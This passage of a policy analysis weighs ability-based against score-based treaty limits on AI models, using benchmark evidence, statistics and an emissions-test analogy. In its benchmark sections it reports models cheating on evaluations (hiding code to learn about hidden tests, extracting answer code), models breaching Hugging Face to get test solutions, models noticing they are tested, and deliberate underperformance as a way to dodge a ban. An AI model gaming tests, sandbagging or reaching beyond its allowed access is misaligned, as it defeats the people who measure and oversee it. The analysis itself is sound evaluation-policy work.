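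| Tools and helpers | Whether the model may use the internet, other AI models or a person's advice | The accused state tests the bare model, and the accuser adds a team of assistants |
| Budget | How much computing, money or time the model may spend on each project | A model that fails on a small budget succeeds on a larger one |
| Attempts | How many tries the model gets, and who picks out the successful one | One success in fifty tries looks the same as regular success |
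| Success rate | What share of the projects the model must complete | Both sides are right about the same results |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) already states some of its results almost this fully. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's testing set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The claim could be false if any of these details were left out.

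In the same post, AISI says it caps the token budget at 2.5 million for most tests so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates their ability. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. It solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. A state that wanted to deny that a model had this ability would prefer the capped result.

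*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how models learn to reason, defines what a model can do relative to a computing budget. For a given model and budget, each task has a probability of success. If the probability is almost zero, the task is out of reach, and if it is above a chosen minimum, the model can do it reliably. Results on tasks in between are erratic, so a panel that may answer only yes or no would need a rule for them.

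With the five elements added, Clause A might read:

> With its terms fixed, Clause A reads: "Each party shall prohibit any AI model that completes at least half of a fair sample of software research projects that would each take a skilled person a month. The model must complete them at the first attempt, at a computing cost of no more than $50,000 per project, and with no human help except repairs to equipment. It may use any tools and instructions. Any reliable evidence may be used to show that a model meets these conditions."

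The figures are invented. The two sides could still disagree under this version, for instance over whether a sample is fair, but they would be arguing about the same thing.

### Why the success rate matters

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5's time horizon on METR's original task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

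Suppose a treaty banned models able to do four-hour software tasks. On the same measurements, Opus 4.5 would exceed the limit if "able" meant succeeding half the time, but fall far below it if "able" meant succeeding four times in five, because its time horizon at that success rate is about a ninth of the limit.

The number of attempts matters almost as much. METR fits a smooth curve to the results, and a curve through these two points gives about a 53% chance of success on a four-hour task. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 78% with two attempts and 89% with three. A ban with an 80% threshold would therefore cover the model if it were allowed three attempts but not if it were allowed one. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model that misinterprets a task will often do so again. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. In a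 cyberattack success may be obvious, but picking one good research result out of ten takes a skilled person, and an accused state could argue that this counts as human help.

Even after settling the success rate, the panel could not be confident whether the model exceeded the four-hour limit, because the statistical error was too large. METR's 95% interval for the 50% figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, although METR thought the top of the range was probably noise from having too few long tasks. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for recent models.

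In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

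A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts fails an 80% standard, because a model with a true success rate of 80% would score three or fewer less than once in a thousand such tests. The same result doesn't show whether the model meets a 50% standard, because a model with a true rate of 50% would score three or fewer about one time in six. An attacker might not care about either standard, because if the true rate is 30% and each attempt is independent, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

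A real attacker may not get ten attempts, however. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and didn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, whereas a failed first attempt on a guarded network might end the attack. The right success rate therefore depends on the harm the treaty addresses. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful abilities, success in a single situation may be enough for concern. In automated research, by contrast, a model that fails at nine projects in ten may not speed anything up.

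### Evidence from outside a test suite

Clause A allows the panel to combine test results with other evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian networks as one way to do this. A Bayesian network maps how facts depend on one another, and its probabilities change as analysts add evidence from benchmarks, security exercises and incidents.

In a simplified example, the panel begins with a 20% belief that a model has an ability, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then learns of an event that is ten times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't, and the odds become 10 to 4, or 71%. Next, the model fails a test, a result half as likely if it has the ability as if it doesn't, and the odds fall to 5 to 4, or 56%. The difficult part is choosing the "ten times" and the "half". Jackson and colleagues warn that experts find it hard to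 give well-calibrated figures, and panel members from rival states would have reason to choose different ones.

**Randomised trials.** A trial can measure how much a model helps people, which is what the company thresholds for known biological weapons address. This is separate from what the model can do alone, and Harding and Sharadin leave it for another paper. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial.

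The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in laboratory research. They had equipment and safety training but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

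Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure. Chance easily explains this difference. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though even this gap fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have modestly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

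The models did help people get started. Participants with AI made more progress in almost every stage and finished the cell task about six days sooner. They struggled when they needed exact DNA sequences, which the models often got wrong. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues note that leading models already outperform experts on written biology tests. A treaty limit based on those tests alone could have banned models that made little measurable difference to novices in the lab.

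The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear, because so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, detecting a doubling of the 6.6% rate would take about 500 participants, more than three times as many as the trial had. The trial also tested mid-2025 models with beginners, so it didn't measure how much later models help trained people. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, half a year after the last session, and a panel in a dispute probably couldn't wait that long.

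Developers use their own models for months, on real projects and with generous budgets, so their records may contain the most direct evidence under Clause A, such as a log of a month-long project that the model finished without help. A panel would have to check for coincidence, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, because the model might have copied an existing solution or an engineer might have done the decisive part. The panel would also need records of failed attempts, because twelve finished projects could mean an 80% success rate if the company tried 15, or 6% if it tried 200. However, the accused state would decide which records inspectors saw.

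**Staff judgment.** Staff who work with a model every day can notice abilities that no test suite covers, but they may have reasons to overstate or understate them. A company may gain customers or influence by describing its model as powerful. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview after sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating the model's cyber skills. Under a treaty, describing a model as powerful could make it illegal, which would give staff a reason to understate its abilities. Panels could give more weight to statements that went against the speaker's interest, and to internal messages that staff wrote before any dispute began.

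**Real incidents.** When a model does something harmful outside a test, nobody can object that the conditions were artificial. The panel still has to establish which model was responsible, what tools it had and whether a person directed it. In the summer of 2026, several OpenAI models took part in a breach of another company's systems during an evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased, unnamed model had a key role and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. To reproduce the behaviour, an outside panel would need the developer to preserve such a model and hand it over.

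A lack of incidents is weaker evidence of what a model can do. Sceptics of the claims about Mythos Preview noted that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. But safeguards, a shortage of skilled attackers or luck could explain the lack of a catastrophe as well as a lack of ability could.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic decide

OpenAI had to apply a definition based on ability to its Astra model in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical cyber level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI said it based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. It then gathered more evidence for about three weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

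The finding describes an ability, and OpenAI attached no score to it. OpenAI believed that "with the right tools and access" Astra could discover weaknesses that nobody had noticed and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems, without a human directing every stage. Like Harding and Sharadin's account, the phrase about tools concerns what the model can do under favourable conditions. The finding does not state a success rate or a budget, or define "many". These omissions did little harm in a company's own decision, because the result was a duty to add safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Under a ban, the same finding would have made the model illegal, and OpenAI would have had a strong reason to contest the undefined terms.

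The company's staff made the finding with access to the model and the test results, and no one was arguing against them. They could also use an intermediate verdict for three weeks, an option that a panel restricted to yes or no would not have.

One of Anthropic's two criteria for its automated AI research threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, which staff can't establish by testing the model. They have to compare progress over time with a baseline, using an index of capability and records of how the company works, and then judge what caused the change. Anterola and colleagues measured a few months of faster progress, which was not enough to show whether the faster pace was sustained or what caused it.

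A sustained pace takes time to observe. If a panel required a full year at double speed, it could confirm the acceleration only after the developer had made two normal years of progress. By then the model that started it would be out of date, and the concern would be its successors. The criterion can work for a company that wants to know when to strengthen its safeguards, but a ban meant to stop the acceleration would need earlier evidence.

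### Can anyone prove that a model lacks an ability?

The main objection to ability-based wording is that testers can show a model has an ability but can hardly ever show it lacks one. By definition, a model has an ability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, so one set-up in which it does so is enough to prove the ability. To prove that it lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out every combination of tools, instructions and budget, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that researchers can only infer a model's capabilities from its observed behaviour. It adds that users have often found ways to bring out new abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to think step by step.

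AISI's tests in 2026 show that a negative result can be out of date within weeks. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, which represented an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model had completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts and the 32-step one in 6 of 10.

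A developer in this position could never clear itself completely, because whenever its model failed a test, an accuser could say the testers hadn't tried hard enough. Taken to its limit, the objection implies that Clause A is unfair to honest states.

Absence is harder to prove than presence, but the objection overstates the difference, because presence is also harder to prove than it sounds. Luck, memorised answers and hidden human help can all produce a success, and one success is weak evidence that a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* distinguishes claims that an ability is absent, partly present or robustly present. An accuser who has to prove a robust ability needs to show repeated success across varied tasks, and the accused can respond with new tasks on which the model fails.

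Testers can prove that a model lacks a capability once the treaty clause specifies the test conditions and the success rate that counts as having it. A single failure may come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) observes, but a long run of failures under stated conditions limits how high the true success rate could be. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Testers need 59 straight failures to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. At 100 million tokens per attempt, 59 attempts would use 5.9 billion tokens, which is expensive but possible. A clause that sets the threshold at 50% would need far fewer attempts than one that forbids any success.

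A proof that a model lacks a capability covers only the set-up that the testers used. If the clause refers to "any tools", someone can always propose one that the testers didn't try. If it names the tools, the budget and the instructions, the panel can prove that the capability is absent under those conditions, but the clause is then close to Clause T, and a capable model that needs a different tool becomes lawful. Fixing more details therefore makes it easier to clear innocent developers but also helps guilty ones avoid detection.

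Testers can reduce the problem by leaving a wide margin. A model that fails at one-day projects, even with hints, a generous budget and some extra training, is unlikely to manage month-long ones in a slightly better harness. AI abilities are uneven, so the inference isn't certain, but a panel could reasonably rely on it. The method doesn't work for models close to the treaty's limit, which are the ones states are most likely to dispute.

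For those cases the treaty needs a rule on who bears the burden of proof. If the accuser bears it, the panel never has to find that an ability is absent, only that nobody has proved it, and the model stays lawful until better evidence appears. If the developer bears it, doubt is enough for a violation, and a state must keep its model below a threshold that it can't locate precisely. Astra, for example, would have been lawful under the first rule until OpenAI had enough evidence for its finding of 1 September, but forbidden under the second by 7 August, on the strength of the words "cannot rule out".

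## How far can a test score be trusted as a legal line?

Clause T would spare the panel most of these arguments about proof, because anyone could repeat the test and a developer could learn its score in advance. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, comes close to what a treaty would need. Its owner, Epoch AI, publishes the full instructions given to the model. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may reason, run Python programs of up to 30 seconds each, and use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, but once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. It earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, so no examiner has to judge partial work. Outsiders accept such scores as settling a question. For example, Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market that opened in July 2025, promised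 to settle its bets by the results on Epoch AI's website.

A treaty would also need test scores to place each model on the correct side of the line. In 2026, several leading models scored above or below a plausible line depending on which harness, scoring rule or tasks testers used.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model.

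The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and in which the model selects which notes to keep as it plays. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

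| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With a legal limit of 60%, as in Clause T, Astra would be prohibited if tested on the Standard harness at maximum effort but legal if tested one effort setting lower. With a limit of 80%, the choice of harness alone would determine whether Astra was legal. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

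A spending limit wouldn't have excluded the high scores. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000. A cap of $20,000 would have ruled out every run on the Standard harness and allowed four of the six runs on the other harness.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

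OpenAI wanted a high score and had a good technical argument for the harness that produced one. Under a ban it would want a low score, and it would have a good argument for the Standard harness, which ARC Prize keeps so that it can compare all companies' models under equal conditions. Equal conditions suit a ranking, but a ban is meant to catch what a model can do at its best, and testing every model with the same simple harness may hide that.

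Developers and independent testers have already disagreed about a score in this way. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported its o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own testing software. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used more powerful software around the model, allowed it more computing, or tested it on a different selection of problems. Epoch AI could not tell which, because it had no part in OpenAI's runs. A panel that received only the accused state's score would be in the same position.

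### How to count a cheating model

Even with a fixed harness, a test score depends on what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

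METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it discarded them, the estimate was 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

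A ban on models with a time horizon of a month or more (roughly 160 hours of work) would cover Sol only if testers counted cheating as success. A 40-hour limit would cover it if they either counted cheating as success or discarded the cheating attempts. Under METR's usual rule, Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, so it would be lawful under both limits. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this result put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

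None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that steals the answer hasn't done the task, but it might have done it honestly if it had found no shortcut. Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated can distort the result if it cheats mostly on the hard tasks. Negotiators could write one of the rules into Protocol P, but if they chose METR's, cheating would lower a model's score and help keep it lawful. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the developer would gain from instructions that encouraged cheating.

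METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Clause T would bar a panel from doing the same. METR's conclusion also has a weakness, since OpenAI supplied much of the evidence and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

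### Faulty tasks

A suite can also contain tasks that nobody could pass, or that a model can pass with poor work. SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard measure of AI coding ability. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a description of a bug from real open-source software. The model changes the code and succeeds if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks, with three checking each.

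*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable person or model. The most common fault was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the task description. One test looked for a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

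The 82 faulty tasks make up about a sixth of the suite. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. If a treaty had set its limit at 85%, the model most likely to exceed it would have been one that had seen the answers.

OpenAI advised developers to use a newer suite, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers found 249. Some tests reject correct work, and others are so weak that they accept incomplete work. The weak tests affected 9.4% of the suite by the engineers' count and 4.1% by the automated review's.

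Two careful reviews can differ on how many tasks to remove, and removing them can change whether a model is lawful. Suppose a model passes 402 of the 731 tasks, or 55%, and 50 of those passes are on the 200 tasks that the automated review found broken. Without those tasks, its score is 352 of 531, or 66%. Under a 60% limit, the model would go from lawful to forbidden. The accuser would want the corrected score, and the accused could reply that the treaty names the original suite.

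Tests written by experts can also contain many errors. Professional mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. The test therefore remains useful for comparing models, but the change is a serious problem for a legal limit because a general rise in scores can push some models over the line. If the treaty adopted corrections automatically, a model could be lawful on 11 June and forbidden the next day without any change to it.

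### Luck near the line

Even a perfect test suite gives varying results. Suppose testers draw 100 tasks at random from a very large pool, and a model breaks the limit if it completes 60 or more. Its true pass rate is the share of the whole pool it would complete.

If the legal line is 60 of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 55% should be lawful. The chance that it completes exactly *k* of the 100 tasks is C(100, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks from 100. Adding these chances for every *k* from 60 to 100 gives about 0.183, so the model crosses the line in about 18% of runs. The chance that it stays below the line in five independent runs is 0.817⁵, or about 36%, so an accuser who may demand five tests has about a 64% chance of obtaining at least one violation.

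A model with a true rate of 65% should be unlawful, but it scores below 60% in about one run in eight. A developer allowed to run five tests and report only one has about an even chance of getting a lawful score.

Clause T names a fixed suite of 100 tasks, so results don't vary with which tasks are drawn for each repeat. But if the tasks the designers originally chose happen to suit a certain model, they will suit it every time, and repeating the test will not correct the error.

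Test results are often too imprecise to show whether a model is above or below a legal limit. In 2025 GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by a single problem, a difference that was not statistically significant. A limit between the two scores would have banned GPT-5 Pro and permitted Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because of that one problem. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A limit of 240 minutes (four hours) falls inside that range, so the estimate could not settle whether the model was over it.

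### Leaked answers and training to the test

Models learn from public text that may include the test. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found that three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could each reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's identification number. This can happen without cheating by developers, because the tasks come from public software projects that many companies use for training. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

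A model can also look up an answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, estimated that Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, according to Hyrax (2026). When Cursor blocked the change histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

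Keeping the tasks secret would help, but the people who pay for a test may want to see them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, including 28 of the 48 non-public Tier 4 problems in the first version, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI held and 55% of those that Epoch AI had kept back. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with so few problems the comparison could easily miss a moderate leak.

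Even when a test question is kept secret, published work may contain a shortcut to the answer. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, quoted by longform.social, suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that OpenAI models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026 to obtain test solutions. An international testing body would have to guard its tasks from the models it tests as well as from states.

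Developers can also raise a score without any leak by training a model heavily on tasks of the same type. Results from ExploitBench, an older test of whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks, suggest how large the combined effect of leaks and such training may be. OpenAI worried that its models had seen some of these weaknesses in training, so it built a second version from weaknesses that had appeared between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%.

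Both models would exceed a 60% limit on the original version of the test but stay within it on the new one. The gap can't be attributed to leakage alone, because the newer weaknesses may also be harder to exploit. Astra used two previously unknown weaknesses during the second test, so its score of 39% hardly shows that it is harmless.

Under a ban, leaked test tasks would usually hurt the developer, because they raise the model's score. An accused state could not defend itself under Clause T by proving that its model had only memorised the answers. A dishonest developer could instead use leaked tasks to lower the score, by training its model to do badly on those tasks alone.

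### Does the test measure the ability?

**Construct validity** is the extent to which a test measures what its users want to know about. A written driving exam may be fair, secret and free of errors and still be a poor measure of whether someone can park.

Astra's mathematics results show how much a score can depend on the choice of test. It scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 problems, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 that Epoch AI keeps private. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom then tested it on 68 problems associated with the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, and could spend $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

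Either suite could reasonably serve as a measure of research-level mathematics. The Tier 4 problems already have known answers, but nobody had solved the Erdős problems. If a treaty banned models with "research-level mathematical ability" and defined that ability by performance on one of these suites, whether it banned Astra would depend on which suite the drafters picked.

Skill in one field is also a weak guide to skill in another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 Astra led on mathematics tests but scored 164 on Epoch AI's software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If Suite S contained only software tasks, it could miss a model that was good at designing experiments.

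The largest gap is between performing well on test tasks and being dangerous. CSIS argues that a skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it removes a real obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply the centrifuges needed to do it. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus than those with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no such advantage when novices had to do the core tasks in a laboratory.

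Jackson and colleagues assess AI systems as a whole, including tools and interfaces, because the danger depends on the combination. They also find no consensus on the best way to model these risks. Without an agreed measure of danger, nobody can show that it begins at 60% on Suite S.

A preventive ban also makes the test threshold hard to check. To confirm that a score of 60% marks the feared ability, researchers would want to see whether it separates models that have the ability from models that lack it. But if the treaty works, no models with the ability will exist. The treaty's designers have to set the line by extrapolating from weaker systems, and the ban would make it illegal to build the model that could prove them wrong. Ability-based wording leaves the same gap in knowledge, but it doesn't commit the parties to a number they can't check.

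Models can also recognise that they are being tested and may perform differently. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

### How quickly a test ages

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of it and most leading models solved none of it (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). The record rose to 31% in January 2026 and then to 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, Astra reached 97.6%.

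The last figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from the corrected set, on which models generally score higher. But the corrections don't explain most of the rise. On the same corrected problems, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.0%, so Astra's lead over them reflects a difference between models. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose even faster, with the best pass rate on its public tasks going from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

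Negotiators who chose a 60% limit on Tier 4 in July 2025 would have thought models were far from reaching it. By September 2026, at least five models from two companies had exceeded it. A treaty takes years to negotiate, so the parties could easily sign one with a limit that their own models had already exceeded.

Fast progress on a test doesn't always mean the test is flawed. If 60% marked a dangerous ability, then five models had that ability, and the ban would be working as intended. The score becomes a bad legal line when it stops tracking the ability, for instance because developers have trained their models on thousands of similar problems. Near 100%, the score also can no longer distinguish a model slightly above the line from one far beyond it, which matters if the treaty has several levels.

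Newer tests may be harder to use in law. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argues that designers of reasoning tests now have to give up at least one of four features: a text-only format, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models. A treaty could use longer tasks, but each attempt would then cost much more. Giving up easy grading would do the most damage, because a test that depends on examiners' opinions would bring back the disputes that a score was supposed to prevent.

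### What careful drafting can repair

A fixed protocol such as Protocol P settles the disputes over harness and scoring if it also covers reasoning effort and the treatment of cheating, and requires testers to report every run. But it limits testers to the elicitation methods known when the drafters wrote it. A treaty that had adopted the official ARC-AGI-3 harness in early 2026 would have recorded 13.3% for Sol on the public games, although changing two settings raised the score to 38.3%. The drafters could count the highest score from several named harnesses, but this would still leave out any harness invented later. AI developers could also learn to pass the fixed test with models that are more capable in use, as vehicle makers learned to pass a fixed laboratory test with vehicles that polluted far more on the road.

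Secret tasks prevent a model from memorising the answers, provided that an independent body writes them, no developer holds a copy and the testing machine has no internet access. Secrecy also removes some of the benefits of a score, because a developer can't run a secret test in private. The body could publish a practice set, as Epoch AI does with 12 of its 338 FrontierMath problems. A state whose model narrowly failed would also want to inspect the tasks, and the errors found in SWE-bench and FrontierMath would give it good reason to suspect more. But the body could no longer use any task exposed by an inspection.

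The body can reduce errors by auditing the tasks before the treaty relies on them, and AI systems now make such audits easier. OpenAI used AI agents to examine SWE-Bench Pro, and Epoch AI used AI assistance in its review of FrontierMath. Some disagreement will probably remain, as with the two counts of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so a treaty would need a rule on who decides whether a task is sound.

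An error margin protects compliant models that are close to the line. Take a compliant model with a true success rate of exactly 60% and a suite of 100 tasks. To keep the chance of wrongly finding it in breach below 5%, the panel would have to set the threshold at 69 passes. A model with a true rate of 65%, which is over the limit, would then be found in breach in only about 23% of runs. With 1,000 tasks, the panel could set the threshold at 63%, and the model at 65% would be found in breach about nine times in ten. Enlarging the suite works well for short questions but badly for month-long projects, since even METR's enlarged suite has few tasks as long as a working day.

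Careful drafting of the treaty cannot make a test measure the right thing or keep it informative as models change. If Suite S rewards something other than the ability the parties fear, a stricter protocol only makes the wrong result more consistent. The parties can agree to replace an outdated suite, but whoever chooses the new tasks and threshold will know by then which states' models would cross it.

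## What happened when vehicle emissions were limited by a laboratory test?

For decades, governments have set numerical limits on vehicle pollution and used a laboratory test to check compliance, much as Clause T would do for AI. Lawmakers foresaw that manufacturers might evade the test and added a broader rule to prevent this, but European judges still disagree about what that rule forbids.

### Inside the European test

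A **test cycle** is the fixed laboratory drive during which testers measure a vehicle's emissions. The European Union introduced one such cycle, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), with its emission standards of 2000. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and Others* (Cockerill, 2026), a judgment on claims by diesel car owners in England and Wales, explains the procedure.

Before the test, the car stands for at least six hours in a room at 20 to 30°C. A driver then follows a target speed shown on a monitor while the wheels turn on rollers that imitate road resistance. The test repeats an urban driving pattern four times, with frequent stops and no speed above 50 km/h, then adds a faster section that briefly reaches 120 km/h. The drive covers 11 km in just under 20 minutes. Even at the cycle's sharpest acceleration, a car would take about 17 seconds to reach 50 km/h from a standstill.

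Testers collect the exhaust in a bag and divide the weight of each pollutant by the distance driven. They adjust the result for the extra pollution a car emits when it burns soot off its filter, and for wear over 160,000 km. The diesel cases concern nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm health. A diesel car could emit no more than 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard and 80 under Euro 6. Because the result is an average over the whole drive, an engine may exceed the limit for part of it and still pass.

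A manufacturer whose model passes the test can obtain type approval, a certificate from one member state that allows sales throughout the EU. The test's speeds, gear changes and temperatures are public, so engineers can run it themselves years before a model goes on sale.

### Why engines suited the test better than the road

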